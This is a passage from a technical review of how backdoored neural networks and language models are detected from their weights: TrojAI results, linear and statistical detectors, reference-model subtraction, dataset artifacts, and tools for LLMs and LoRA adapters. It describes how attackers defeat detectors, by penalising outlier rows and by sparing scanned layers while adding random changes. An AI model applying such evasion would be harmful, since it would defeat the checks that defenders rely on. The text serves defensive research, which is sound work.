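where AUCₖ measures how well weight *k* alone separates the labelled networks. It keeps the top 1,000. A weight with an AUC of 0.2 is as useful as one with 0.8, because the coefficient can be negative.

Both steps use the labels, so an artifact can affect the detector before the final classifier exists. In the invented example, a weight that accurately tracked the number of epochs would have an AUC of 0.80 and would rank above a weight with a real but weaker trace of the trojan and an AUC of 0.70.

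Some weights also separate the training networks purely by chance. Suppose a design has 10 million weights, none of them related to the label, and the round provides 20 trojaned and 20 clean networks. The 1,000 weights that best separate the two groups would each have an AUC of roughly 0.84 or more, or 0.16 or less, on those 40 networks. With 100 networks in each group, the upper cutoff falls to about 0.66. Weights selected by chance fail on the test set, which is one reason the method needs many training networks, generally about 50 per design. In round 9, which used language networks, there were only about 23 for each combination of task and design, and many of the classifiers did poorly. After Huster's team added the published test networks, which brought the number to about 93, every classifier reached an AUC of at least 0.6 on the holdout set, and the average was 0.77.

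More networks do not remove an artifact, however. A larger sample only makes it easier to find.

Before fitting the final classifier, the method divides each tensor by the standard deviation of its weights. It can also subtract a reference model, which helps in rounds where all networks started from the same model. The division happens to remove artifacts that scale all of a layer's weights equally. For example, if longer training had doubled every weight in a layer, the division would cancel the doubling. It does not remove changes in the relative sizes of the weights.

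The table gives the AUCs of both methods in TrojAI's rounds. The linear results are for Base, the main version, which does not sort the weights. The last column gives the best competing leaderboard entry in Huster's comparison. A dash means that the method or the comparison did not cover the round.

| Round | Task | Weight statistics (ICSI) | Linear classification (Base) | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
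| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Game-playing agents | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Game-playing agents | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

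Except in round 13, these results are strong for methods that use no knowledge of images, text or games. Huster's team used the same method in every round, while its competitors generally tailored their detectors to each one. In most rounds, ICSI's detector took less than an hour in total to process all the networks. Its probabilities were less reliable than its rankings. In round 18 its cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than guessing, because it assigned high probabilities to some wrong answers.

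Dataset artifacts could explain success even on such different tasks. The developers fitted a new classifier for each round, and with the linear method they fitted one for each design within a round, so a different artifact could have helped each time. The rounds also share organisers as well as trojans, and an organiser's habits can carry over from one round to the next.

Network size is a slightly better clue. For a fixed dataset and trigger type, ICSI's team found that detection got worse as networks got larger. This fits the idea that a large network has spare capacity in which small changes can add up to a trojan, while a small network needs larger changes to individual weights. In round 9, the linear method likewise did worse on RoBERTa, the most complex of the three language models used for question answering, than on the other two. There is no obvious reason for an artifact such as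 training length to fade as networks grow. But larger networks also give the classifier more values to sift through with the same number of examples, and Reese and colleagues warn that this alone could cause the decline.

### Why the order of the weights matters

The linear method compares the weight at a given position across networks, which makes sense only if that position plays the same role in each network. It usually doesn't when the networks were trained from random initial weights, because the order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Each unit combines incoming signals and passes on a result, so swapping two units along with all their incoming and outgoing connections doesn't change what the network computes. A layer with 100 units has 100! equivalent arrangements, a number with 158 digits, and training from random weights is equally likely to produce any of them.

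Suppose a layer has three weights, which are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in random order in every clean network, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 in random order in every trojaned one. The first position holds the 0.9 in only a third of the trojaned networks, so classifying networks by the weight in that position gives an AUC of 0.56. If the detector first sorts each network's weights from smallest to largest, the last position is always 0.3 for a clean network and 0.9 for a trojaned one, so its AUC is 1.0. A linear rule could also separate these networks without sorting, by adding up the three weights, but in a layer with 10,000 weights, the ordinary variation of the others would hide one unusual value in the sum.

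Huster and colleagues tested sorting on the networks of the 2022 NeurIPS challenge, which were trained from random starting weights. They used the 250 labelled networks for each image dataset, repeatedly holding out 10% for testing.

| Image dataset | Network design | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Small convolutional network | 0.54 | 0.87 |
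| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | ResNet | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | ResNet | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | Vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |

Without sorting, the method was close to guessing on MNIST and GTSRB. Sorting also mattered for 400 networks that the team itself trained on pictures of clothing. With sorting, 20 training networks were enough for an AUC above 0.95, but without it the results were very poor. The clean and trojaned networks among these 400 had the same average accuracy to two decimal places, so a difference in accuracy is unlikely to explain how the method told them apart.

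Sorting can make detection worse when all the networks started from the same trained model, because their units already line up and sorting discards the information about position. On round 11's ResNets, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80. But the sorted version scored 0.99 on that round's leaderboard, the same as Base, and Huster's team does not explain the difference.

The improvement from sorting shows that the classifier needed comparable positions, but not which differences between networks it used. A sorted tensor is in effect a very detailed list of percentiles, with the minimum first, the median in the middle and the maximum last. Sorting therefore makes the linear method much like ICSI's, since both use the kind of numbers from which Eilertsen and colleagues identified datasets and optimisers. Sorting would align the effects of longer training just as well as the effects of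 a trojan.

CIFAR-100 is the exception, because a linear rule reached an AUC of 1.0 there without sorting the units. If the units were in random order, no position within a hidden layer could be much more informative than others of its kind, and an unsorted linear rule could do little more than add up the weights. To separate the networks perfectly, it would need a difference that affects a whole layer in the same direction, or one in the few places where order is fixed, such as the connections to the image's colour channels and to the output classes. Alternatively, the networks may not have been independent at the start, in which case their units could line up without sorting.

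Either the trojan or the extra stage of training that the trojaned networks went through could in principle shift a whole layer. The network design can't be the whole explanation, because the CIFAR-10 networks had the same design and the score on them was only 0.71. Huster's team offers no explanation. Testing on the held-out networks can't settle the matter, because they came from the same labelled set and would share any artifact in it. A perfect score where the theory predicts a poor one is a good reason to examine how the organisers made that group of networks.

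### Where the linear method failed

Learning from raw weights failed most clearly in Round 13, whose networks locate and label objects in images. Huster's team submitted seven versions of its detector, with and without steps such as sorting and tensor selection, and their AUCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The Base version had a cross-entropy of 1.14, so it often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

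The trojans could still be found by searching for their triggers. ODSCAN, a trigger-inversion detector from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, won the round this way with an AUC of 0.93. It chooses pairs of object classes and searches for a small polygon patch that makes the network mistake one class for the other, then checks how reliably and how confidently the patch works. ODSCAN therefore has to find evidence in the network's behaviour, and it produces a patch that a person can inspect and try out, whereas a weight classifier produces only a probability.

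Huster's team attributes its failure to a difference between the training and test sets, which it says had different distributions and triggers. The description in NIST's *object-detection-feb2023* does not mention such a difference, but it suggests that the method would have struggled anyway. NIST released 128 training networks in three designs. Each network was trained on aerial photographs or on one of two kinds of street scene with invented traffic signs added. One design had no networks for the aerial photographs because training was unstable, which left eight combinations of design and picture source. If the organisers spread the networks evenly, each combination had 16, of which about eight were trojaned. A trojan could change an object's label, delete its box, move the box or add a new one, so a classifier would have had about two examples of each effect per combination.

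The linear method had an AUC of 0.96 in round 10, which was also about object detection. That round had 144 training networks, two designs and a single collection of photographs, COCO. According to the final report, this simpler set-up favoured detectors that learn from labelled networks. The organisers had also deliberately made round 13 harder. Majurski (2023) said in *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard* that the round 13 networks had more spare capacity than networks trained on COCO, which should make a trojan less noticeable in the weights.

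Other ways of using the weights had mixed results. ICSI's statistics reached 0.75, though the detector needed about 34 hours for the round because it computed so many features and singular values. SRI analysed weight gradients, which show how the network's weights would change in response to particular inputs, and got 0.51. The team got 0.76 when it instead analysed how the network confused one class with another on pictures containing candidate triggers.

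The linear method's high scores in the other rounds evidently depended on having training networks that closely resembled the test networks, which is also the condition under which an artifact carries over from one set to the other. The contrast with round 13 does not prove that the method relied on artifacts in those rounds, because a genuine trace of a trojan might look different for each trigger and picture source, and a classifier with too few examples would miss it. If a strong artifact that a linear rule could use had run through all of round 13's networks, Base would have scored well above 0.52.

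### Predicting what a trojan should do

An older method involves almost no learning from labels. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) predicts where one kind of trojan should leave a mark in the weights, then checks there. This kind of trojan has a trigger that makes the network assign any picture to one target class, such as a sticker that makes it classify every traffic sign as a speed limit sign.

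Their argument concerns the final layer. The rest of the network reduces a picture to a list of features, *z*, and the final layer has one row of weights for each class. Multiplying row *W*ᵢ by the features gives the score for class *i*. In most image networks, a step called a ReLU has just replaced all negative features with zero, so none of the numbers in *z* is negative. During training, each update changes the row to

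*W*ᵢ + η · E[(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ) *z*].

Here η is the learning rate, *y*ᵢ is 1 if the picture is labelled *i* and 0 otherwise, *ŷ*ᵢ is the probability the network currently gives class *i*, and E is the average over the training pictures. The factor (*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ) is positive only for pictures labelled *i*. Those pictures raise the row's weights in proportion to their features, and all other pictures lower them.

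In a clean network, only pictures of a class push up the weights in that class's row. Poisoned pictures change this for the target class. A stop sign with a sticker still has most of the features of a stop sign, but it is labeled as the target class, so it pushes up the target row's weights for stop-sign features as well as for the sticker. Poisoned pictures from every other class do the same with their own features, so the average weight in the target row should end up higher than in the other rows.

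The argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The effect could be small, because clean stop signs still push the target row down on the same features, and a network could in principle rely only on Δ. Experiments are needed to determine whether the effect is large enough to notice.

To measure it, Fields and colleagues used Dixon's Q test, a standard check for a single outlier in a small sample. They averaged the weights in each row and calculated

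*Q* = (largest average − second largest) / (largest average − smallest).

Suppose a network has eight classes with average weights of −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 12, in thousandths. The two highest averages are 10 apart and the range is 16, so *Q*, the gap divided by the range, is 0.63. This is above 0.468, the threshold in published tables for an outlier among eight values at 90% confidence. The network is therefore probably trojaned, and the class averaging 12 is the likely target.

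The team applied this to 174 trojaned and 502 clean networks from TrojAI. For polygon triggers, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the trojaned networks and raised false alarms on 3.8% of the clean ones. For Instagram-style colour filters, the paper's text and its table of thresholds disagree. The text reports that the test missed 2% of these trojans with 9% false alarms, but the table lists about 16% missed at the same false alarm rate. The table looks more reliable, because it also shows that missing fewer than 5% would mean false alarms on about 45% of clean networks. Under the argument above, the effect should be weaker for filters, because a filter changes the whole image and fewer of the original features survive.

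An artifact has far fewer ways to influence this method, because the test uses a single quantity chosen in advance instead of a classifier that searches for whatever predicts the label. Training that scaled up the whole final layer would not change *Q*, since doubling every average doubles both the gap and the range. An artifact would have to affect one class differently from the others. The team used labels only to pick thresholds, by looking at the scores of known clean and trojaned networks. A shared threshold could still benefit from an artifact if one network design naturally had higher values of *Q* and was more common among the trojaned networks.

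An unbalanced training set is one artifact that could single out a class. Poisoning adds pictures to the target class, and a row might grow simply because its class has more examples. Fields and colleagues checked this with German traffic signs, where one class has 210 training pictures and another has 2,250. The target's row stood out clearly whichever of the two classes they chose, and clean networks trained on the same unbalanced data had no such outlier. In a larger test on traffic signs, *Q* perfectly separated 20 clean networks from 40 trojaned ones with triggers of various sizes and positions.

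On the TrojAI networks, *Q* also tended to rise with the share of training data that the organisers had poisoned, with a correlation of 0.27 for polygon triggers and 0.51 for filter triggers. This suggests that *Q* reflects the poisoning itself rather than some unrelated difference in how the organisers made clean and trojaned networks, though the correlation for polygon triggers is weak.

The test can miss a trojan even when the weights shift in the predicted direction. In a network that estimates people's ages, a trojan raised the average weight of the target row and lowered those of the other rows, as expected. But the target row's average had started unusually low, so it did not become the largest, and the test missed the trojan. The test also does not apply to trojans that do not send all inputs to one class, or to networks without a suitable final layer.

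An attacker who knows the test can defeat it. The team trained traffic-sign networks with an added penalty for any gap between the target row's average and the overall average, and the outlier disappeared. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 97.6% to 95.8%, and the trigger's success rate fell from 99.1% to 98.3%. The trigger still worked without the enlarged row, so the enlargement is a by-product of how the trojan was inserted. The penalty also left a new mark, as many weights in the target row took on nearly the same small negative value.

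### Language models in 2026

Recent detectors for language models divide in the same way. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that learns from labelled examples of LoRA adapters, files of weight changes that people share online. The detector uses one layer's changes to four matrices used for attention, the mechanism by which the model relates words to one another. It computes five numbers for each matrix's change: its largest singular value, its Frobenius norm, the largest singular value's share of the total, how evenly the singular values are spread, and how heavy the tails of the weight distribution are. Logistic regression on the resulting 20 numbers correctly classified all 50 clean and 50 trojaned test adapters for each of three language models.

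These features are based on the idea that a trojan is a simple rule linking a trigger to a fixed response, so it should be concentrated in few directions. As expected, the two measures of size were the weakest, with average AUCs between 0.57 and 0.65 when used alone. But the best single measure was different for each of the three models, and the classifier could use whichever worked.

How the team made the two groups therefore matters. The clean training adapters came from eight datasets, including mathematics, programming and general instructions, with 50 adapters per dataset. The paper's overview of the benchmark classifies the trojaned adapters by trigger and share of poisoned data rather than by dataset. If the trojaned adapters came from a narrower range of ordinary data, or trained for a different number of steps, the 20 numbers could reflect this. The test adapters used new random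 seeds, but the clean ones came from four of the same eight datasets and the trojaned ones had the same types of trigger. A shortcut learned in training would therefore have worked on them too. Either an unusually clear trace of the trojan or an unnoticed difference between the groups could explain a perfect score.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that does not need a set of networks labelled clean or trojaned. It computes a statistic from the weights of a fine-tuned language model and uses it to rank the tokens (words and word fragments) in the model's vocabulary. The top-ranked token is part of the trigger phrase. An artifact such as training length could make a network look suspicious, but it is hard to see how it could cause a token from the trigger to rank first.

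This evidence is stronger than a high classifier score, but an informed attacker can evade both this method and the outlier test. Khilar describes an attacker who excludes the layers the method scans from the malicious training and adds random changes of a normal size to them. The method then recovered the trigger in none of 16 models, and the trojan still worked every time in the eight models with these random changes.

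## Why is a trojan easier to spot when all networks start from the same model?

The language models and LoRA adapters in these recent studies all began with public models that a defender can also download. A developer can train a network from random weights or fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a new purpose. This choice greatly affects weight analysis, whether or not the network has a trojan.

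Two networks that start from different random weights can be equally accurate but end up with very different weights. Fine-tuning usually makes only small changes, so networks fine-tuned from the same model stay close to it and to each other. A defender who has that original model can use it as a reference model and subtract its weights from a suspect network's, leaving only the changes made by fine-tuning.

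Suppose a source model has four weights. One developer fine-tunes it on ordinary data. Another adds poisoned examples, which mainly move the third weight.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Overall size (Frobenius norm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.30 | −0.60 | 1.158 |
| Clean network | 0.81 | −0.51 | 0.30 | −0.59 | 1.164 |
| Trojaned network | 0.81 | −0.51 | 0.35 | −0.59 | 1.178 |
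| Clean minus source | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.017 |
| Trojaned minus source | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.053 |

The two fine-tuned networks differ in overall size by about 1%, which would be easy to miss. Subtracting the starting model's weights from each shows that the trojaned network changed three times as much as the clean one, and the third weight accounts for the whole difference.

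A shared source model also helps a detector that doesn't subtract the source's weights. Suppose a trojan raises one weight by 0.01, and the weight is otherwise normally distributed. Among networks trained from random weights, the standard deviation of this weight might be 0.1, and the weight alone would separate clean from trojaned networks with an AUC of 0.53. Among networks fine-tuned from one source, the standard deviation might be 0.005, and the AUC would be 0.92. Subtracting the source shifts this weight by the same amount in every network, so the AUC would stay at 0.92.

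### What the organisers concluded

Reese and colleagues judge that fine-tuning from a single source made detection "significantly easier", because a detector could search the changes made by fine-tuning for anything odd. TrojAI's organisers therefore trained networks from random weights when feasible. The object detection rounds were among the first to use public pre-trained models instead, and all the language-model rounds used them because training even a small language model from scratch takes so much computing power.

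Fine-tuning is also realistic. One threat the programme considered was an attacker who downloads a model from a site such as Hugging Face, fine-tunes a trojan into it and re-uploads it under a similar name. In that case, the defender may well be able to find the original.

Scores from different rounds are a poor test of the organisers' judgement, because the rounds also differ in their tasks, triggers and number of networks. Weight analysis can fail even when networks share a source. The linear classifier scored 0.52 in round 13, whose object detectors started from pre-trained models. Weight analysis can also succeed without a shared source, since the same method scored 1.00 in round 14, whose game-playing agents started from random weights.

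Huster and colleagues do not explain the round 14 result. It is as puzzling as their perfect score on the unsorted CIFAR-100 networks and could have the same causes.

### Results with and without a reference model

Huster's team ran its classifier with and without subtracting a reference model, and did the same for a version that sorts the weights. The table gives the AUCs.

| Round | Starting weights | Unsorted, with reference | Unsorted, without | Sorted, with reference | Sorted, without |
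|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Pre-trained | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 11 | Pre-trained | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 13 | Pre-trained | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 15 | Pre-trained | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 14 | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | Random | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

In rounds 10, 11 and 15, the unsorted classifier did better with a reference model. With a test set of 100 clean and 100 trojaned networks, a gap as small as round 11's could easily be due to chance, but gaps of 0.06 or 0.07 probably would not be. The reference model also made the classifier's probabilities more reliable. In round 15, for example, it cut the cross-entropy from 0.46 to 0.25.

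Subtraction alone does not change how well a linear rule can separate clean and trojaned networks, so the improvement must come from its effect on the other steps. One of these steps divides each block of weights by its standard deviation. Without subtraction, the standard deviation is nearly the same for every network because it mostly reflects the source's weights. Subtracting those weights first makes it reflect the typical size of the changes, so dividing by it puts every network's changes on the same scale.

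A shared source may matter more than these modest gaps suggest, because even the version without a reference was used on networks fine-tuned from one source, whose weights already lined up. To measure the value of a shared source, researchers would have to train networks for the same task with and without one, using the same triggers.

Subtraction can also hurt. In round 15, it lowered the sorted classifier's AUC from 0.91 to 0.81. Sorting the changes removes the information about which of the source's weights the fine-tuning moved, but Huster and colleagues do not say whether this caused the drop.

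Subtracting the original model's weights can matter more to a method that has no labelled networks to learn from. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) look for prompts that set off a backdoor in a fine-tuned language model. They subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and use the leading singular vectors of the difference as the main directions of change. They then record how strongly ordinary prompts activate each direction, and flag any prompt whose activation falls outside the usual range. Across nine kinds of backdoored model, this caught 93% to 100% of uses of the trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. When they took the directions from the fine-tuned model's full weights instead, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

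*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses the same kind of directions to inspect a model before deployment. It translates each direction into the tokens that the direction makes more or less likely, so a person can look for signs of a backdoor.

### What else subtraction can reveal

Subtracting the source model's weights leaves every change made by fine-tuning, including any artifact. In the four-weight example, if the developer of the clean network had trained it for longer and moved every weight three times as far, the size of the change would be 0.052, almost the same as the trojaned network's 0.053. If most clean networks in a competition had less fine-tuning than the trojaned ones, a detector could score well by measuring the size of the change. Without subtraction, this difference would be much harder to see.

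The linear classifier's division would remove this cue, but real training rarely scales every change by the same factor, so some effect of training length would probably remain. The division also doesn't remove the effects of differences in the training data. If the developers fine-tuned the clean networks on less varied data, or on different subjects, the changes would differ in direction as well as size.

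In the extreme case, a competition's clean networks are untouched copies of the public model. Subtracting the public model's weights would then leave exactly zero for every clean network and a nonzero difference for every trojaned one. A detector could score an AUC of 1.0 by checking whether the weights had changed, but it would wrongly flag every harmless fine-tuned model outside the competition. TrojAI avoided this in its llm-pretrain-apr2024 round by fine-tuning the clean models too, with the same range of settings as the trojaned ones.

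### The memorised phrases

The trojans in that round left a different kind of trace. The models had memorised trigger phrases, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", and completed them after the first word. According to Reese and colleagues, the organisers wrote these phrases by hand and paired each with a fixed response, which the models also learned word for word.

BAIT, a detector from the Purdue and Massachusetts team, looks for the memorised response without needing the trigger. It makes the model begin its answers to a set of ordinary prompts with a chosen token, then checks whether the same continuation is very likely across the prompts. It repeats this for every token in the vocabulary. If the model has memorised a response, starting with the first token of that response should make the rest very likely. BAIT scored an AUC of 1.00 in the round.

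The team also fine-tuned 110 open models, half clean and half backdoored, and tested BAIT on them. Both groups used the same datasets and base models, with varied seeds and numbers of epochs. Across these models, TrojAI's models and a few commercial ones, BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods adapted from trigger searches. BAIT was therefore not just detecting fine-tuning.

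The memorised response is close to the trojan itself, because a model that always gives the same reply to its trigger has to store that reply. The memorised trigger phrase is a by-product of inserting the trojan. If the organisers had also fine-tuned some clean models on texts with the same phrase and ordinary answers, those models would probably have learned to complete "mercury" too, and a detector that relied on the phrase would have flagged them.

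The organisers later kept fixed words or phrases as triggers but made them change the meaning of the model's answer. They used a Llama model to create poisoned versions of answers in a public instruction dataset. One trojaned model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product related to the question. It also wrote advertisements that were not in its training data, so a detector like BAIT had no single response to recover. However, a model could still memorise a fixed trigger of several words.

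### Traces of harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave a clear trace even when there is no trojan. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on specialised data, such as documents containing false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and the model it was fine-tuned from on 10,000 random web texts, and averaged the difference in their activations (internal signals) over the first few tokens. The texts were unrelated to the training, but the average difference still pointed to the subject of the training. For one of the cake models, it translated into tokens such as "Culinary".

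The researchers gave these results to an AI agent, along with what the model wrote when they exaggerated the difference. With at most five test prompts, the agent identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with 50 prompts. On a subset of ten models, the first agent did about as well when the researchers replaced the exact source with an earlier version from before its general chat training.

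Minder and colleagues think these traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always favoring baking. When the researchers removed this tendency from models trained on false facts, the models did worse on their training documents, and two of the three model types did better on ordinary web text.

Two further comparisons support this explanation. Broad chat training left little or no trace, and mixing unrelated web text into the specialised data weakened the trace. Adding just one unrelated document for every ten specialised ones clearly weakened it. With equal amounts, the agent on average failed to identify even the general subject. The mixing also made some models learn the false facts less well, Llama most of all, which may partly explain the weaker trace.

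A competition would therefore have an artifact if its trojaned models were trained on narrower data than its clean ones. The effect was probably small in llm-pretrain-apr2024, where only 1% or 2% of the trojaned models' training data was poisoned. Those models still memorised the trigger phrases, so a large amount of ordinary data does not prevent every kind of trace.

### Adapters with matched training

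A LoRA adapter is already a set of changes to a base model, so a detector can examine those changes without subtracting the base model's weights. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) closely matched the training of clean and backdoored adapters. All of them learned to recognise malicious prompts from the same 546 examples, with the same settings and 200 training steps. The backdoored adapters also saw poisoned examples, usually between 15 and 24.

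For a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, measuring how much the size of an adapter's changes varied between parts of the model perfectly separated the 30 backdoored adapters from the four clean ones. Training length cannot explain this result, but four clean adapters give only a rough idea of how much clean adapters vary.

The same measure had an AUC of only 0.65 on a related model with seven billion parameters, where the random seed affected the measure more than the poisoning did. The adapters shared a base model but did not all have the same starting point, because LoRA's added matrices start partly from random numbers.

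The measure also depended heavily on the adapter's rank, which limits how many independent directions its changes can have. A threshold set on rank-16 adapters missed every backdoored adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. If a competition used higher ranks for its trojaned adapters than for its clean ones, a detector could score well just by recognising the rank.

The size of the changes was the weakest clue in the adapters that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues studied. In Lelle's adapters, however, size was the best clue, and several measures of how concentrated the changes were in a few directions performed close to chance. One possible reason for the difference is that Puertolas Merenciano's clean adapters came from eight datasets, so the size of their changes could vary for many reasons unrelated to trojans. The two studies also used different triggers and examined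 different parts of the models, so this comparison can't show whether the datasets explain the difference.

Puertolas Merenciano's team found more direct evidence of the trojan in its Llama adapters, some of which were trained to output "HACKED". The team translated the main direction of one matrix's change into its 20 most favoured tokens and looked for forms of "HACK". None appeared for the clean adapters. For the backdoored ones, the first such token ranked about fifth on average when 5% of the training data was poisoned, and about tenth at 3%. Like the trigger tokens that Khilar's method recovered, this word is hard to explain by an artifact. At 1%, however, the word was nearly always missing. The detector still made no mistakes on the test adapters, so it must have been using something else to detect the ones poisoned at 1%.

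### Comparing a suspect with clean fine-tuned models

The clean and trojaned networks are most closely matched in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026). Bulut fine-tuned a small language model to write code for web requests. When a prompt contained the trigger, the backdoored versions wrote code that sent the request to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". Each backdoored version had a clean partner trained on the same tasks, and only the answers to tasks with the trigger phrase differed.

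A program subtracted the original model's weights from each fine-tuned model's weights and listed the tokens that the changes affected most. It also counted how many models in a separate clean fine-tuned group showed the same effect, which helped to screen out the normal results of fine-tuning. GPT-6 Astra read this one-page list and flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the lines that revealed the new address, but 41 when Bulut instead removed the same number of other lines.

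Bulut also ran the kind of control that would have helped with the "mercury" trigger. The training answers for some clean models contained ".invalid" as often as those for the backdoored models, but only when the task asked for such an address. GPT-6 Astra flagged 5 of these 640 models. The list rarely included ".invalid" for them, probably because the original model could already write such addresses on request and had nothing new to learn. Including a word in the training answers was therefore not enough to produce the trace, though it might be for an unfamiliar phrase.

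The method found none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. GPT-6 Astra flagged 41 of them when it instead saw how the adapters changed the model's predictions on six ordinary tasks, so their backdoors were detectable. The adapters did not change the part of the model behind the most informative half of the list.

In an earlier experiment, Bulut gave a language model the weights and let it write its own analysis code. It identified the backdoored model in all 17 pairs of one clean and one backdoored fine-tuned model, but flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models when judging each model alone. Subtracting the source model still leaves all the ordinary effects of fine-tuning, and to identify them, an analyst can compare against a clean model that had the same training. Competition entrants often have such clean models in the training set, while a defender who downloads a single fine-tuned model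 usually has only the source model.

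## Do detectors' results depend on how the networks were trained?

TrojAI's organisers recorded how they trained every network, so researchers can check whether detectors did better on networks trained one way than another. NIST researchers made this comparison for 16 of the programme's detection rounds, and Reese and colleagues give the results in the final report. The NIST researchers wanted to know which networks are hard to classify, not to find shortcuts, and their results are weaker evidence about shortcuts than they may seem.

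### How the study worked

For each round, the researchers first selected which detectors to study. By default, a detector needed an AUC of at least 0.85, a cross-entropy below 0.5, and results for more than half of the networks. The researchers left out the training networks because a detector may have memorised them. They also dropped any setting that never varied, was unique to each network, or closely tracked another setting. In the February 2021 image round (round 4), this cut the list from 60 settings to 32. The settings include some properties nobody chose, such as the finished network's accuracy.

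They then fitted a decision tree for each detector to predict, from a network's settings, whether the detector would classify that network correctly. For instance, a tree might predict a mistake whenever a network was trained for more than four epochs with a batch size above 4.

To measure how much each setting mattered, the researchers used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the facts that went into it. Suppose that, with no information about a network, the tree predicts that a detector will be right 84% of the time. Adding the fact that the network was trained for many epochs lowers the prediction to 75%. Adding only the fact that the batches were large lowers it to 81%, and adding both lowers it to 70%. The number of epochs therefore accounts for 9 points of the drop if it is added first and 11 if it is added second, while the batch size accounts for 3 points if added first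 and 5 if added second. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, 10 points for the number of epochs and 4 for the batch size, which add up to the full 14-point drop.

The researchers averaged the absolute values over the networks. In round 10, on object detection, the number of epochs scored 0.143, meaning that it moved the trees' estimates by about 14 percentage points on average. These averages don't show whether a factor raised or lowered the estimates, so for most rounds the researchers also compared the detectors' accuracy on either side of a cutoff.

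### Where accuracy varied

Some of the differences were large.

| Round | Task | Easier networks | Harder networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | Under 4 epochs: 94% | 4 epochs or more: 75% |
| 10 | Object detection | Batch size 4 or less: 92% | Batch size above 4: 81% |
| 11 | Image classification | More than 15 classes: 87% | Fewer than 15 classes: 76% |
| 12 | PDF malware | tanh activation: 94% | Other activations: 85% |
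| 15 | Question answering | MobileBERT: 94% | Other designs: 78% |

An activation function, such as tanh, turns a unit's combined input into its output. MobileBERT is a compact language model. Round 15 used three network designs in equal numbers. The published figures imply that the detectors were right on 74% of the TinyRoBERTa networks and 82% of those with the third design.

Detectors' results can differ between training methods even when the dataset has no flaw. Karra (2020) trained trojaned networks to read handwritten digits and found that the batch size, the type of trigger and the share of poisoned data all affected whether the network learned the trojan. How a network learns a trojan may also affect how easy the trojan is to detect.

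The number of epochs is especially hard to interpret. Round 10's settings included a rule for stopping training early, so the length of training depended partly on how well each network was learning. A trojan that was hard to learn could have both prolonged training and been hard to detect, in which case the extra epochs would not have caused the detectors' mistakes. The final report is also inconsistent, because its text lists the number of epochs among the settings that made no difference in round 10, while its table ranks epochs first.

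### Where it did not, and where rounds disagree

In many rounds, the network's design and the source of its training data had little effect on detection accuracy. In round 4, the design changed accuracy by about 0.5 percentage points and the set of background images changed it by 0.9. In rounds 6, 8 and 9, which used language networks, neither the design nor the source dataset changed it by more than 2 points. The same was true of the leading detectors in round 13, the harder object detection round.

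These averages can hide differences between teams. Design had little effect overall in round 11, but Indiana University's detectors were right on 95% of the ResNet networks and only 67% of the MobileNet ones. In round 13, only the Purdue team's detectors met the usual thresholds. The researchers relaxed the thresholds to include detectors from ICSI and SRI, which were about three times as sensitive to the settings as Purdue's. ICSI's detectors use weight statistics, which depend on how a network was trained, so the greater sensitivity would be expected if they were partly responding to training. But they also made more mistakes, which leaves more variation for the settings to explain.

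Several effects reversed from one round to another.

| Setting | Harder to classify | The opposite result |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | More epochs, in rounds 6, 10 and 13 | Fewer epochs, in rounds 4, 9 and 22 |
| Activation | tanh, in round 17 (86%, against 91% for the others) | Others, in round 12 (85%, against 94% for tanh) |
| Layers | 7 or more, in round 12 (83%, against 90%) | Fewer than 5, in round 17 (87%, against 95%) |
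| Batch size | Larger, in rounds 9 and 10 | Smaller, in rounds 15 and 22 |
| Network's own performance | Lower, in rounds 4 and 10 | Higher, in rounds 11 and 13 |

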